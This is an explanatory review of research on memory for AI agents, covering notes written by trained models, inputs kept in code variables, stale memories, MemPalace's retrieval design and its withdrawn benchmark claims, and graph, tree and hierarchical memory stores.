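| Success rate | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
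|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain files | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Untrained, Mem0 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 10.9% | 19.7% |
| Untrained, Letta Code | 12.6% | 14.8% | 32.0% | 11.7% | 17.8% |
| Trained, memory tools | 16.7% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 25.3% |
| Trained, summaries | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Trained, files | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

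Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training, since the model trained with summaries gained nearly as much. Files outperformed summaries by 6.4 points on average, but only the gap in AutoResearch is clearly larger than chance by itself. The extra files seem to matter more than the continuation file, since a model trained with only the continuation file averaged 41.8%, less than the model with summaries.

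Luo and colleagues also checked whether the agent was using what it had written. Average success fell by 14.1 points when they emptied its files at the first clearing of the context, and by 11.5 points when they replaced the files with ones from an unrelated task. The agent did not use optional notes very often, although the share of episodes in which it wrote something beyond the required file, found it later and used it rose from 8.0% early in training to 20.9% at the end.

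The second paper, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* by Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), came out in November and uses a teacher instead of task rewards. The small model acts, and a larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, scores every token it writes, including those in its notes. If the student gave a token the probability p and the teacher would have given it q, the training signal is

A = log q − log p

A positive signal makes the student more likely to produce the token in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the student gave a token in a note a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. This signal applies directly to every note, unlike a reward for the finished task.

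The new set of environments drops DeepResearch and adds office work and website design. The rewards and tool format also changed, and the untrained model now averages 45.3% instead of 17.4%, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

| Average success rate, five environments | |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, with files | 45.3% |
| Best other memory method, trained with the teacher | 51.8% |
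| Files, trained on task rewards as in September | 54.2% |
| Files, trained with the teacher | 64.6% |
| The teacher itself | 76.0% |

The result held up across five training runs, which averaged 64.9%. The researchers also compared forms of memory, keeping the teacher and the tasks the same. Replacing files with memory tools or with compaction lowered the score by 16 to 17 points, which was most of the gain from training.

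This is probably because models are more familiar with files. The code they are trained on contains huge numbers of file commands and very few calls to any particular memory tool. Both the student and the teacher assigned higher token probabilities to file operations than to memory tool calls or compaction. Memory actions made up 21.6% of the student's actions when it used files, compared with 7.8% with memory tools and 5.9% with compaction, so training with files had more examples to improve. The teacher was also better at distinguishing notes that fitted the current task from notes for another task when it used files, choosing correctly in 76.5% of cases, compared with at most 70.0% for the other two methods.

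The content of the notes also mattered. When the researchers excluded the tokens in memory files from the training signal, most of the gain disappeared, but excluding the same number of random tokens lowered the average only to 63.3%. Outside the training environments, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.9 points on each of two public tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro V2. Some of that improvement may come from general coding practice rather than better notes.

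These papers are the best evidence that the form of an agent's memory matters independently of its content. However, they come from one team and cover models of up to 9 billion parameters within single tasks. A leading model of late 2026 may have much less trouble with unfamiliar memory tools.

### Keeping the input in a variable

An agent can also leave material outside its context from the start. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for reading the input. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and sends selected pieces, along with a question, to a separate model call. The code stores the answers in other variables, and only a short part of any printed output enters the main model's context.

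The researchers tested GPT-5 on tasks that need different amounts of the input. In one, the model has to answer questions using information found in a few of 1,000 documents. In another, OOLONG, it has to classify almost every entry in a long list and count the results. In the last, OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet certain conditions, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs.

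| Score with GPT-5 | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole input in the context | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in the prompt | 0.0 (too long) | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Input in a variable, with calls to other models | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

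The summarizing agent's score fell from 70.5 to 0.1 because comparing so many pairs is difficult without a program, not because its summaries lost detail. The pairs task is only 32,000 tokens long, which fits easily in GPT-5's window, and GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when it read the whole input. It scored 43.9 when it could work through the variable in code, even without calls to other models. The summarizing agent was also at a disadvantage on the documents, because the researchers had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write its summaries to save money.

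The two OpenCode rows come closer to testing the effect of arrangement, since the harness and the text are the same and only the text's location differs. On OOLONG, where the input fits in the window, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher when the text was in a file. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 8 points higher, but OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder scored 12 points lower. With 50 tasks, chance could produce the 8- and 12-point differences, and the 20-point difference is near the limit of what chance could produce.

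*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction with 20 samples per condition, also had mixed results. On OOLONG, the method raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's improvement is doubtful because, in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but given them in the wrong format. Both models found a single hidden fact every time when they read the text directly, but only 85% and 90% of the time through code. DeepSeek's time per question rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds.

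So a variable or a file helps most when the input doesn't fit in the window or when the answer requires computing over all of the input. Finding every remaining call to the old library is such a task, so the shop agent should use a search command rather than read 43 files. However, the input in these experiments was complete at the start, so they did not test a history that grows as the agent works.

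### Instruction files in a repository

Many software projects now contain a file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, with instructions for building the code and running the tests, along with local rules for agents to follow. AAIF's *Agent memory* counts such files among the several things developers call memory. People usually write these files, and a harness typically loads them at the start of each session, so the agent doesn't have to decide to write them, remember that they exist or find them.

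Whether an instruction survives compaction depends partly on how it enters the context. If the owners of `billing/` put their ban in an instruction file, the ban is safest when the harness loads that file into the system prompt or rereads it after each compaction. In Chen's experiments, policies in the system prompt survived compaction. If the file is in a subdirectory and the agent just happens to open it at step 50, a later compaction can remove the ban.

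Loading everything also means that every rule takes up space at every step, whether or not it applies, and that the agent receives outdated rules as reliably as current ones. agent-memory-bench's *Leaderboard* uses an ordinary `CLAUDE.md` file as the baseline that memory products have to beat. In 65% of its test conditions, the stored material is outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing, so the best a product can do is avoid wasting effort. This standard is demanding, but it resembles an old software project more than a test in which every stored fact is true and useful would.

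### Plain files and specialized memory systems

In the September paper by Luo and colleagues, the untrained model had similarly low scores with plain files, Mem0 and Letta Code. The differences of up to 2.3 points could be chance. At least for a small model, the choice of memory store made little difference until the model had learned to use one.

Letta (2025) similarly argues that how well an agent remembers often depends more on how well it manages context and calls tools than on the memory tool itself. In the company's own test, an agent with ordinary file tools scored 74.0% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long fictional conversations. Letta notes that the benchmark measures retrieval rather than how an agent uses its memory.

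Comparisons on question answering provide little evidence that specialized memory systems work better than simple search. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory systems with three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on three benchmarks, against a baseline that searched the original text for passages similar to the question. The memory system scored below the baseline in 90 of the 99 combinations. Each system answered some questions that the baseline missed, but usually got more wrong because it dropped or distorted details when it extracted and rewrote facts. The baseline was not a file-based agent, but it shares with plain files the advantage of keeping the original wording.

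*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared 12 systems on 11 datasets and found that none led on all of them, because each did well only where its structure suited the task. In *Filesystem Memory Audited*, organizing files roughly halved the cost of retrieval in large collections but left the quality of answers about the same.

Memory systems have particular trouble when one update makes other stored facts wrong, as when a person changes jobs and the old commute no longer applies. *MEME* tested six systems on such cases and found an average accuracy of 3%, although the systems retrieved unchanged facts adequately. Better prompts, deeper searches and most stronger models did not close the gap, but a file-based agent was the exception.

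### When notes go out of date

Two weeks after Conor Bronsdon gave an agent a permanent memory, it reported that a vendor's approval was still pending, although the approval had gone through a week earlier. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) also cites a test in which a memory of outdated facts did worse than no memory.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a long series of tasks that each required choosing the right tool, and recorded which tools had worked. Partway through, the right choices changed without notice. After the change, an agent with an append-only memory, which adds entries but never removes them, succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The paper's own method, which stops using an entry after repeated contrary evidence, reached 95.0%.

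No language model took part in this test. Simple programs stood in for the agent and followed whatever the memory recommended, so the exact figures don't predict how a real agent would behave. A model might notice that a note keeps failing and ignore it. The test does show when memory becomes harmful. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that it then follows the note, and b the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

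ξη > b

If an agent retrieves an outdated note in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, its success rate drops by 30 percentage points, and its other notes would have to make up for that.

Overwriting old entries with new ones did not help in the tool test, where it also ended at 21.0%. That method saved only successes, and the program had no new ones to save as long as it followed the old advice. An agent that records only what worked could get stuck in the same way, so failures have to count as evidence against a note. Overwriting was enough when new facts arrived directly. In a separate test with a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered 89.0% of single-fact questions correctly when new values replaced old ones, and 58.3% when the memory kept both. On questions that combined several facts, even Zhou and colleagues' method scored only 4.0%.

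One response is to have a model revise the notes regularly. According to Bronsdon, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced this kind of background revision in 2026 and called it "dreaming". But revision can also do harm. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Dylan Zhang had GPT-5.4 turn correct solutions to visual puzzles into general lessons and repeatedly rewrite them. With the resulting notes, the model failed 54% of the puzzles it had solved without any memory. An agent that only kept or deleted original records did at least as well as every version that rewrote its notes.

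*StaleBench* (2026) shows two ways this can happen. In one system, a larger model merged separate facts into short biographies, such as a motorcycle racer's teams from 2000 to 2021. Another model answered 61.3% of questions correctly from these biographies, compared with 83.3% from a smaller model's shorter notes. It rarely gave the outdated value and more often gave one that was neither the old nor the new one. In another system, a model reviewed the five closest existing facts whenever a new one arrived and could keep, rewrite or delete each. It deleted unaffected facts about other subjects, and a search could no longer find any version of 13.3% of the facts.

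Keeping the originals limits the damage. The agent in *Librarian Agents* (2026) can merge and delete the files it has written, but it can't delete the source documents, and each new file links to its sources. Similarly, the shop agent could record each conclusion with the command that led to it. At step 310, it could then rerun the checkout tests before relying on its note about the payment simulator.

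## Memory palaces, hierarchies and graphs: does the arrangement of a store matter?

Instead of keeping an agent's notes in a plain directory of files, some memory systems sort them into imaginary buildings, arrange them in trees or link them in graphs. Their developers often cite human memory as the reason this should work. Notes could help an agent even if their arrangement doesn't, so a fair test would keep the notes and the search method the same and change only the arrangement.

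### The method of loci

The idea of a memory palace comes from the method of loci (Latin for "places"), a technique that tradition credits to the Greek poet Simonides. Ondřej (2025) describes the technique in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*. A person chooses a space with distinct locations, such as the rooms of a house. They form a vivid and often odd image of each item to remember, and place each image at one of the locations. To recall the items, they imagine walking through the space and looking at each location in turn. Someone with a shopping list might picture milk pouring down the front steps and a hammer tucked into the bed.

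The best-known training study is a 2017 experiment by Martin Dresler and colleagues. According to Ondřej, it included 51 men with no experience of such techniques, who learned lists of 72 items. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, report that six weeks of training raised recall from about 26 words to about 62, and that the gain lasted at least four months. They call this a quadrupling, but 62 is about 2.4 times 26.

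Ondřej combined the experiments that compared the memory palace method with plain repetition and tested recall in order straight after learning. Across adults of all ages, the method raised recall by 0.88 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user would do better than about 81% of people who only repeat the list. In the main analysis of young adults, the effect was 0.42, with a plausible range that extended down to zero, and the corresponding figure is 66%. That analysis also found very strong signs of publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. Ondřej still considers the method powerful but rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low.

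The main figures also exclude experiments in which people read the material instead of hearing it. In one of these, the method outperformed repetition by 0.93 standard deviations for spoken texts but did worse than repetition by 0.76 for written ones. Ondřej excluded the written versions because researchers had designed them so that reading would interfere with the mental images.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from space. The pegword method is similar, but uses a memorized list of words as cues instead of locations. In *Spatial Mnemonic Encoding*, Fellner and colleagues had the same people learn lists of 20 words with both methods, using 20 points along a familiar route or 20 peg words. Ondřej reports that the route worked better in that study, but two earlier experiments found the methods about equal. Any fixed, well-learned series of cues may therefore provide much of the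 benefit.

The memory palace method can use the brain's circuits for navigation, which a database lacks. It seems to help people mainly with recalling items in order. In one experiment, it gave little advantage when they only had to recognize the items. A program can already list everything in an agent's store, in order and word for word. The agent's problem is finding the right passage among thousands, and Dey and Viradecha argue that a spatial label can't improve the calculation that compares a query with stored text.

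### How MemPalace stores text

MemPalace, an open-source memory system released in April 2026, received more than 47,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in two weeks. It applies the method's vocabulary to an agent's notes. A wing holds a broad domain such as a project, a room holds a topic, and a drawer holds a piece of original text. The shop agent's note about the payment simulator might go in a drawer in the "checkout" room of the "online shop" wing.

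Dey and Viradecha examined the code and found that the building exists only as labels. The program cuts each file into 800-character pieces that overlap by 100 characters, and computes an embedding for each piece. It puts all the pieces into one flat collection, with the names of the wing and room attached. A search ranks the pieces by embedding, and if it specifies a room, the database skips every piece with a different room label. Developers have long used such filters in ordinary databases.

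The main test was LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversations that span many sessions.

| Search method | Recall at five |
|---|---|
| Original text, no rooms | 96.6% |
| Original text, boosted by room | 89.4% |
| Compressed text | 84.2% |

Recall at five is the share of questions for which at least one of the first five results comes from a session that contains the answer. The measure is generous because a question that needs facts from two sessions counts as a success even if the search finds only one of them.

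The best result in the table came from a plain search of the original text, without any part of the palace. Anyone can reproduce it with the same database and its standard embedding model. Adding rooms made the search miss 36 more of the 500 questions, too large a difference to be chance. The compressed version, which keeps names, topics and key sentences in a shorthand, missed 62 more than the plain search.

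Recall is also a poor measure of whether a model will answer correctly. Dey and Viradecha put MemPalace's accuracy on full answers at about 67%. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 96.6% recall, then for at least 29 of every 100 questions, the search found a relevant session but the model still answered incorrectly.

### What the maintainers withdrew

In April 2026, an independent researcher known as dial481 published an audit of MemPalace's claims, and the maintainers accepted its criticisms. They had reached their advertised score of 100% on LongMemEval over several rounds, using a language model to reorder the results, and had fixed the last few errors after looking at the questions that failed. They replaced that score with 98.4%, measured on 450 questions they had not used for tuning.

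A second perfect score on the conversation test LoCoMo came from retrieving 50 results per question, which in effect returned the whole conversation. With ten results, recall was 60.3%, or 88.9% when a language model reordered them. The maintainers had also described the compression as lossless and claimed that the system could detect contradictions, although the code detected only exact duplicates.

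The claim most relevant to arrangement was that the palace structure improved retrieval by 34%. Dey and Viradecha explain that the gain came from searching only the relevant wing when it was already known. The gain is compatible with the lower score for rooms on LongMemEval, because filtering by the wrong label can make retrieval worse.

Dey and Viradecha still credit MemPalace with several useful ideas. It keeps the original wording, so no model has to predict, when saving a note, what a later question will need. Saving a note requires no call to a language model, so it is free and works offline. At the start of a session, the system loads only a short text, for which they give various figures between about 170 and 900 tokens. They also think the palace helps people understand and organize what their agent has stored, which is plausible, but they cite no experiment on it.

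The advantage of storing original wording rather than extracted facts has shrunk. Mem0, a competitor of MemPalace, raised its reported LongMemEval score from about 49% to 93.4% in April 2026 with a new extraction method. Such comparisons are unreliable, however. MemPalace's maintainers removed their comparison tables because the tables had listed MemPalace's recall beside other systems' answer accuracy.

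### When filtering by room helps

A simple calculation shows when a room can improve a search. Let r be the chance of choosing the right room and h the recall within that room. A strict filter finds nothing relevant in a wrong room, so its overall recall is

R = r × h

A strict filter improves on plain search only when the probability of choosing the right room, multiplied by the recall within that room, is higher than plain search's recall. With plain search at 96.6% recall, the filter has to choose the right room more than 96.6% of the time, even if the search within the room never fails. If recall within the room is 97%, it has to choose correctly more than 99.6% of the time.

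| Recall of plain search | Right rooms needed if recall within the room is 100% | Right rooms needed if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 96.6% (LongMemEval, five results) | More than 96.6% | Impossible |
| 80% (illustrative) | More than 80% | More than 84.2% |
| 60.3% (LoCoMo, ten results) | More than 60.3% | More than 63.5% |

So rooms add little where plain search already works well. They could help in a large store of similar passages, where plain search is weaker, but similar passages often belong to the same topic and would be in the same room. Filtering by room would then remove mostly easy distractors and leave the ones most likely to mislead a model.

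A boost is less risky than a strict filter because it moves matching passages up the list without excluding the rest. If recall is h₁ when the boosted room is right and h₀ when it is wrong, the overall figure is

R = r × h₁ + (1 − r) × h₀

and the boost helps when

r > (s − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀)

Suppose recall is 100% with the right room and 80% with the wrong one. To beat a plain search with 96.6% recall, the system must choose the right room more than 83% of the time. MemPalace's room-based version scored 89.4%, so it evidently fell below its own threshold, whatever that was. If it searched only the chosen room and had perfect recall within it, that score would mean it chose the wrong room for about one question in ten.

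The calculation comes out better for labels that nobody has to guess. When the shop agent is about to edit `checkout.py`, the harness already has the file's name and can fetch every note attached to that file with almost no risk of looking in the wrong place. The same is true of a project's name or a date. A topic such as "payments" is riskier, because the model has to choose the same topic when it saves the note and when it later searches for it.

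### Trees and graphs

In a tree, each group contains smaller groups, and the agent chooses a branch at every level. With ten branches at each of four levels, the agent reads only 40 labels to reach any one of 10,000 notes. But if each choice is right 95% of the time, only 81% of searches reach the right note without backtracking. If each choice is right 99% of the time, 96% do. Even with two choices, a wing and then a room, each has to be right more than 98.3% of the time to beat MemPalace's plain search.

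A tree therefore makes most sense when the model itself has to read the options, as with a directory listing. A program can quickly compare a query with 10,000 embeddings without first choosing a branch.

A graph stores items as nodes and the relations between them as links. It can help when a relevant note doesn't resemble the question. Suppose one of the shop agent's notes states that the checkout tests need the payment simulator, and another states that a different team must approve changes to the simulator's settings. A search for "checkout tests" would find the first note but could easily miss the second, which never mentions checkout. If the notes were linked, the agent could follow the link from the first to the second.

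But someone or something has to create the right link in advance, and the agent still has to search for its starting point. That search was the weak point in *SAGE*, which also stored memories in a graph. MemPalace also has a small graph of facts, each with the dates between which it was true, but it can follow only one link at a time.

Published scores don't show which structure is best. In Dey and Viradecha's comparison, the graph-based system Zep scores about 85% on tests like LongMemEval, below the 96.6% for MemPalace's flat search, though Dey and Viradecha consider Zep better for questions about relationships. Zep also stores extracted facts while MemPalace keeps the original text, so the gap can't be attributed to the graph.

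### A graph with real coordinates

*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a robot memory that stores every observation with its real coordinates, a time, and a label for its source, such as an object detector. The memory is a graph whose nodes are observations, tasks, summaries and objects. It has separate indexes for structured data (such as times and sources), meaning and position.

When the agent asks where the kitchen is, the system searches for memories about kitchens and averages their coordinates, so no one has to define the kitchen in advance. Coordinates also add information that the text may lack. Two chairs in different rooms can have the same description, and only their coordinates distinguish them. A room label in MemPalace, by contrast, usually repeats information already in the text.

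Rasheed and Kabtoul tested the system in 20 simulated houses. They recorded each tour once and replayed it into every version of the memory, so each received the same observations. Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, answered questions, and another model scored the answers. The researchers compared the full system with a flat store with only a search by meaning and a time filter, and with a chronological stream that favoured recent memories. A fourth version kept the graph but lacked the exact-word matching that normally supplements the search by meaning.

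| Score out of 100 | Full graph | Flat store | Chronological stream | Graph without word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight question types | 80.7 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Average weighted by number of questions | 79 | 64 | 69 | 71 |
| What is at the current location (6 questions) | 83.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| When an object first appeared (13 questions) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
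| Which of two similar houses held an object (53 questions) | 67.9 | 60.9 | 51.4 | 66.5 |

This comparison of a graph with flat memory was controlled in that both used the same observations, but it didn't include a tree. It doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the full system also had summaries, tracked objects, a spatial index and ten search tools. No version removed only the coordinates or only the links.

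Switching off word matching lowered the first average by 12 points, even though the graph stayed the same. Much of the system's advantage could therefore come from how it searches rather than how it arranges memories. However, the losses can't simply be subtracted from one another. The flat store identified when an object first appeared as well as the full system did, while the graph without word matching almost always failed.

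The evidence on position itself is limited. The most striking result for coordinates is the flat store's 50-point loss on questions about the current location, but it comes from only six questions. The chronological stream, which could look up the agent's current surroundings, matched the full system on those six. In a larger test with 136 such questions, the full system scored 63.8, its lowest result on any question type. Rasheed and Kabtoul attribute this mainly to the agent's choice of search tools.

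### A flat log in Minecraft

In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a store with much stronger models and on longer tasks. Their agents played Minecraft, a game where players gather materials to make better tools. In the longer task, the agent had 36,000 steps to defeat a dragon, with 24 milestones along the way.

The harness saves every episode in full, including screenshots, actions and results. It also indexes each episode in one line that gives the time, the agent's coordinates, the type of action, tags such as "stuck", and a short summary of the outcome. The agent searches the index to find an episode, then opens the original screenshots. It keeps its own notes, plans and reusable procedures separately. In one run, the agent recorded a pale animal on a hillside and planned to return for food. When it enlarged the stored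 screenshot, it found that the animal was a wolf, not a sheep.

Su and colleagues tested the index by replacing it with text matching over a flat chronological log. The table also includes two earlier systems: PRO-LONG, which keeps a searchable text log, and VISTA, which stores screenshots and retrieves them by number.

| Milestones reached, out of 24 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 6.0 | 6.3 |
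| PRO-LONG | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| VISTA | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| Full system | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Full system with a flat log | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Full system without stored screenshots | 8.3 | 9.7 |

The drop from 16.0 to 9.3 is far larger than the variation between runs, but the flat log differed from the index in more than layout. Without the index, the agent could no longer search by position, action type or tag, so the test compares a store that has these fields with one that lacks them, rather than two arrangements of the same material.

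With GPT-6 Astra, the flat version also did worse than PRO-LONG, which is a text log without screenshots. If only the arrangement mattered, a flat log with extra screenshots, notes and procedures should have done at least as well, so something else about the modified system may have hurt its performance.

GPT-6 Astra reached between 9 and 10 milestones after each of three quite different changes: using a flat log, removing screenshots, and removing the step in which the agent turns experience into general notes. The list moves from iron tools to diamonds at about that point, so the agents may all have got stuck at the same difficult stage. If so, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much each part contributes.

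The number of runs is also uncertain. Su and colleagues say every result is an average over three runs, but they count only 24 runs with parts removed. Testing four removals on two tasks with two models, three times each, would take 48 runs, so some averages may come from fewer than three.

A second comparison is with VISTA, which stores the same screenshots and lets the agent inspect them in the same way. Su and colleagues argue that VISTA's lower score isolates the effect of the index and the general notes. But only their own agent wrote procedures that it could rerun, and removing those procedures also lowered its scores.

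Two further results suggest that the agents used the recorded places. On the shorter task, which ended with mining a diamond, agents set a new destination in 17% of turns when they opened a stored screenshot and in 7% of turns when they opened no image. Of the 48 new destinations set after viewing a screenshot, 42 were close to where the agent had recorded that screenshot.

In another experiment, new agents had to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that another agent had already explored. They succeeded in 11 of 12 trials when given that agent's full memory and in 1 of 12 when given none. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than those without memory. All of these memories were arranged the same way, so the difference came from what they contained.

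### Separate contexts for planning and execution

A hierarchy can also determine which part of an agent sees which material. *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work among several contexts. A planner keeps the user's request and decides what to do next. For each job that needs tools, the harness creates a temporary executor, which runs the tools and returns only its findings, evidence, sources, status and remaining gaps. Difficult questions go to a separate reasoning context, which returns only its conclusions. The harness discards each of these contexts after it returns its results.

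The planner's context therefore grows slowly even when the agent reads a lot. When its history gets too long, the harness condenses it into three memories: completed milestones, the current plan, and lessons about using the tools.

Wang and colleagues removed the two main parts in turn and ran at least three trials of each version. The table also includes an ordinary agent loop, which keeps everything in one context.

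| Questions answered correctly | BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek-V4 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent loop | 56.6% | 11.8% |
| Full HyMem | 63.0% | 32.0% |
| Without separate reasoning | 58.0% | 13.4% |
| Without memory management | 54.0% | 13.4% |

Removing memory management caused the largest drop on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. Without the three memories, the agent loses its record of goals and finished work whenever its history becomes too long. The drop is evidence that such a record is useful, but little evidence that its arrangement matters, because a record kept in one plain file would probably be useful too.

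Removing separate reasoning comes closer, because the planner then does the same kind of thinking about difficult questions in its own context, where the intermediate steps remain. But the agent also loses the extra turns that the separate sessions allowed, so it reasons less overall. On BrowseComp-Plus, the score dropped 5 points over 150 questions, which could be chance.

The 18.6-point drop on GAIA is much larger but may have another cause. DeepSeek-V4 handled the auxiliary language tasks in every version, even when Qwen3-32B was the agent. If those tasks included condensing the results of the separate sessions, removing the sessions also took away help from a stronger model.

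The benefits of the full system also varied with the model and the difficulty of the question. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-V4 answered 30% of the hardest BrowseComp-Plus questions with HyMem and 14% with the ordinary loop, but it did slightly worse with HyMem on the easy ones. Qwen3-32B's overall score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 32.0% to 25.3% with HyMem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method depends on how reliably a model follows the required formats.

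Splitting an agent's work across separate contexts can keep a rule from reaching the component that must follow it. In HyMem, the planner always receives the user's request, but the executor receives only its own prompt, the planner's directive and the notes on tools. If the shop agent worked this way and the ban on `billing/` came from the user, the ban would reach the executor, which runs the commands, only if the planner repeated it in the directive or it appeared in the notes. A harness could avoid this by copying standing rules into the context of every component that can change files.
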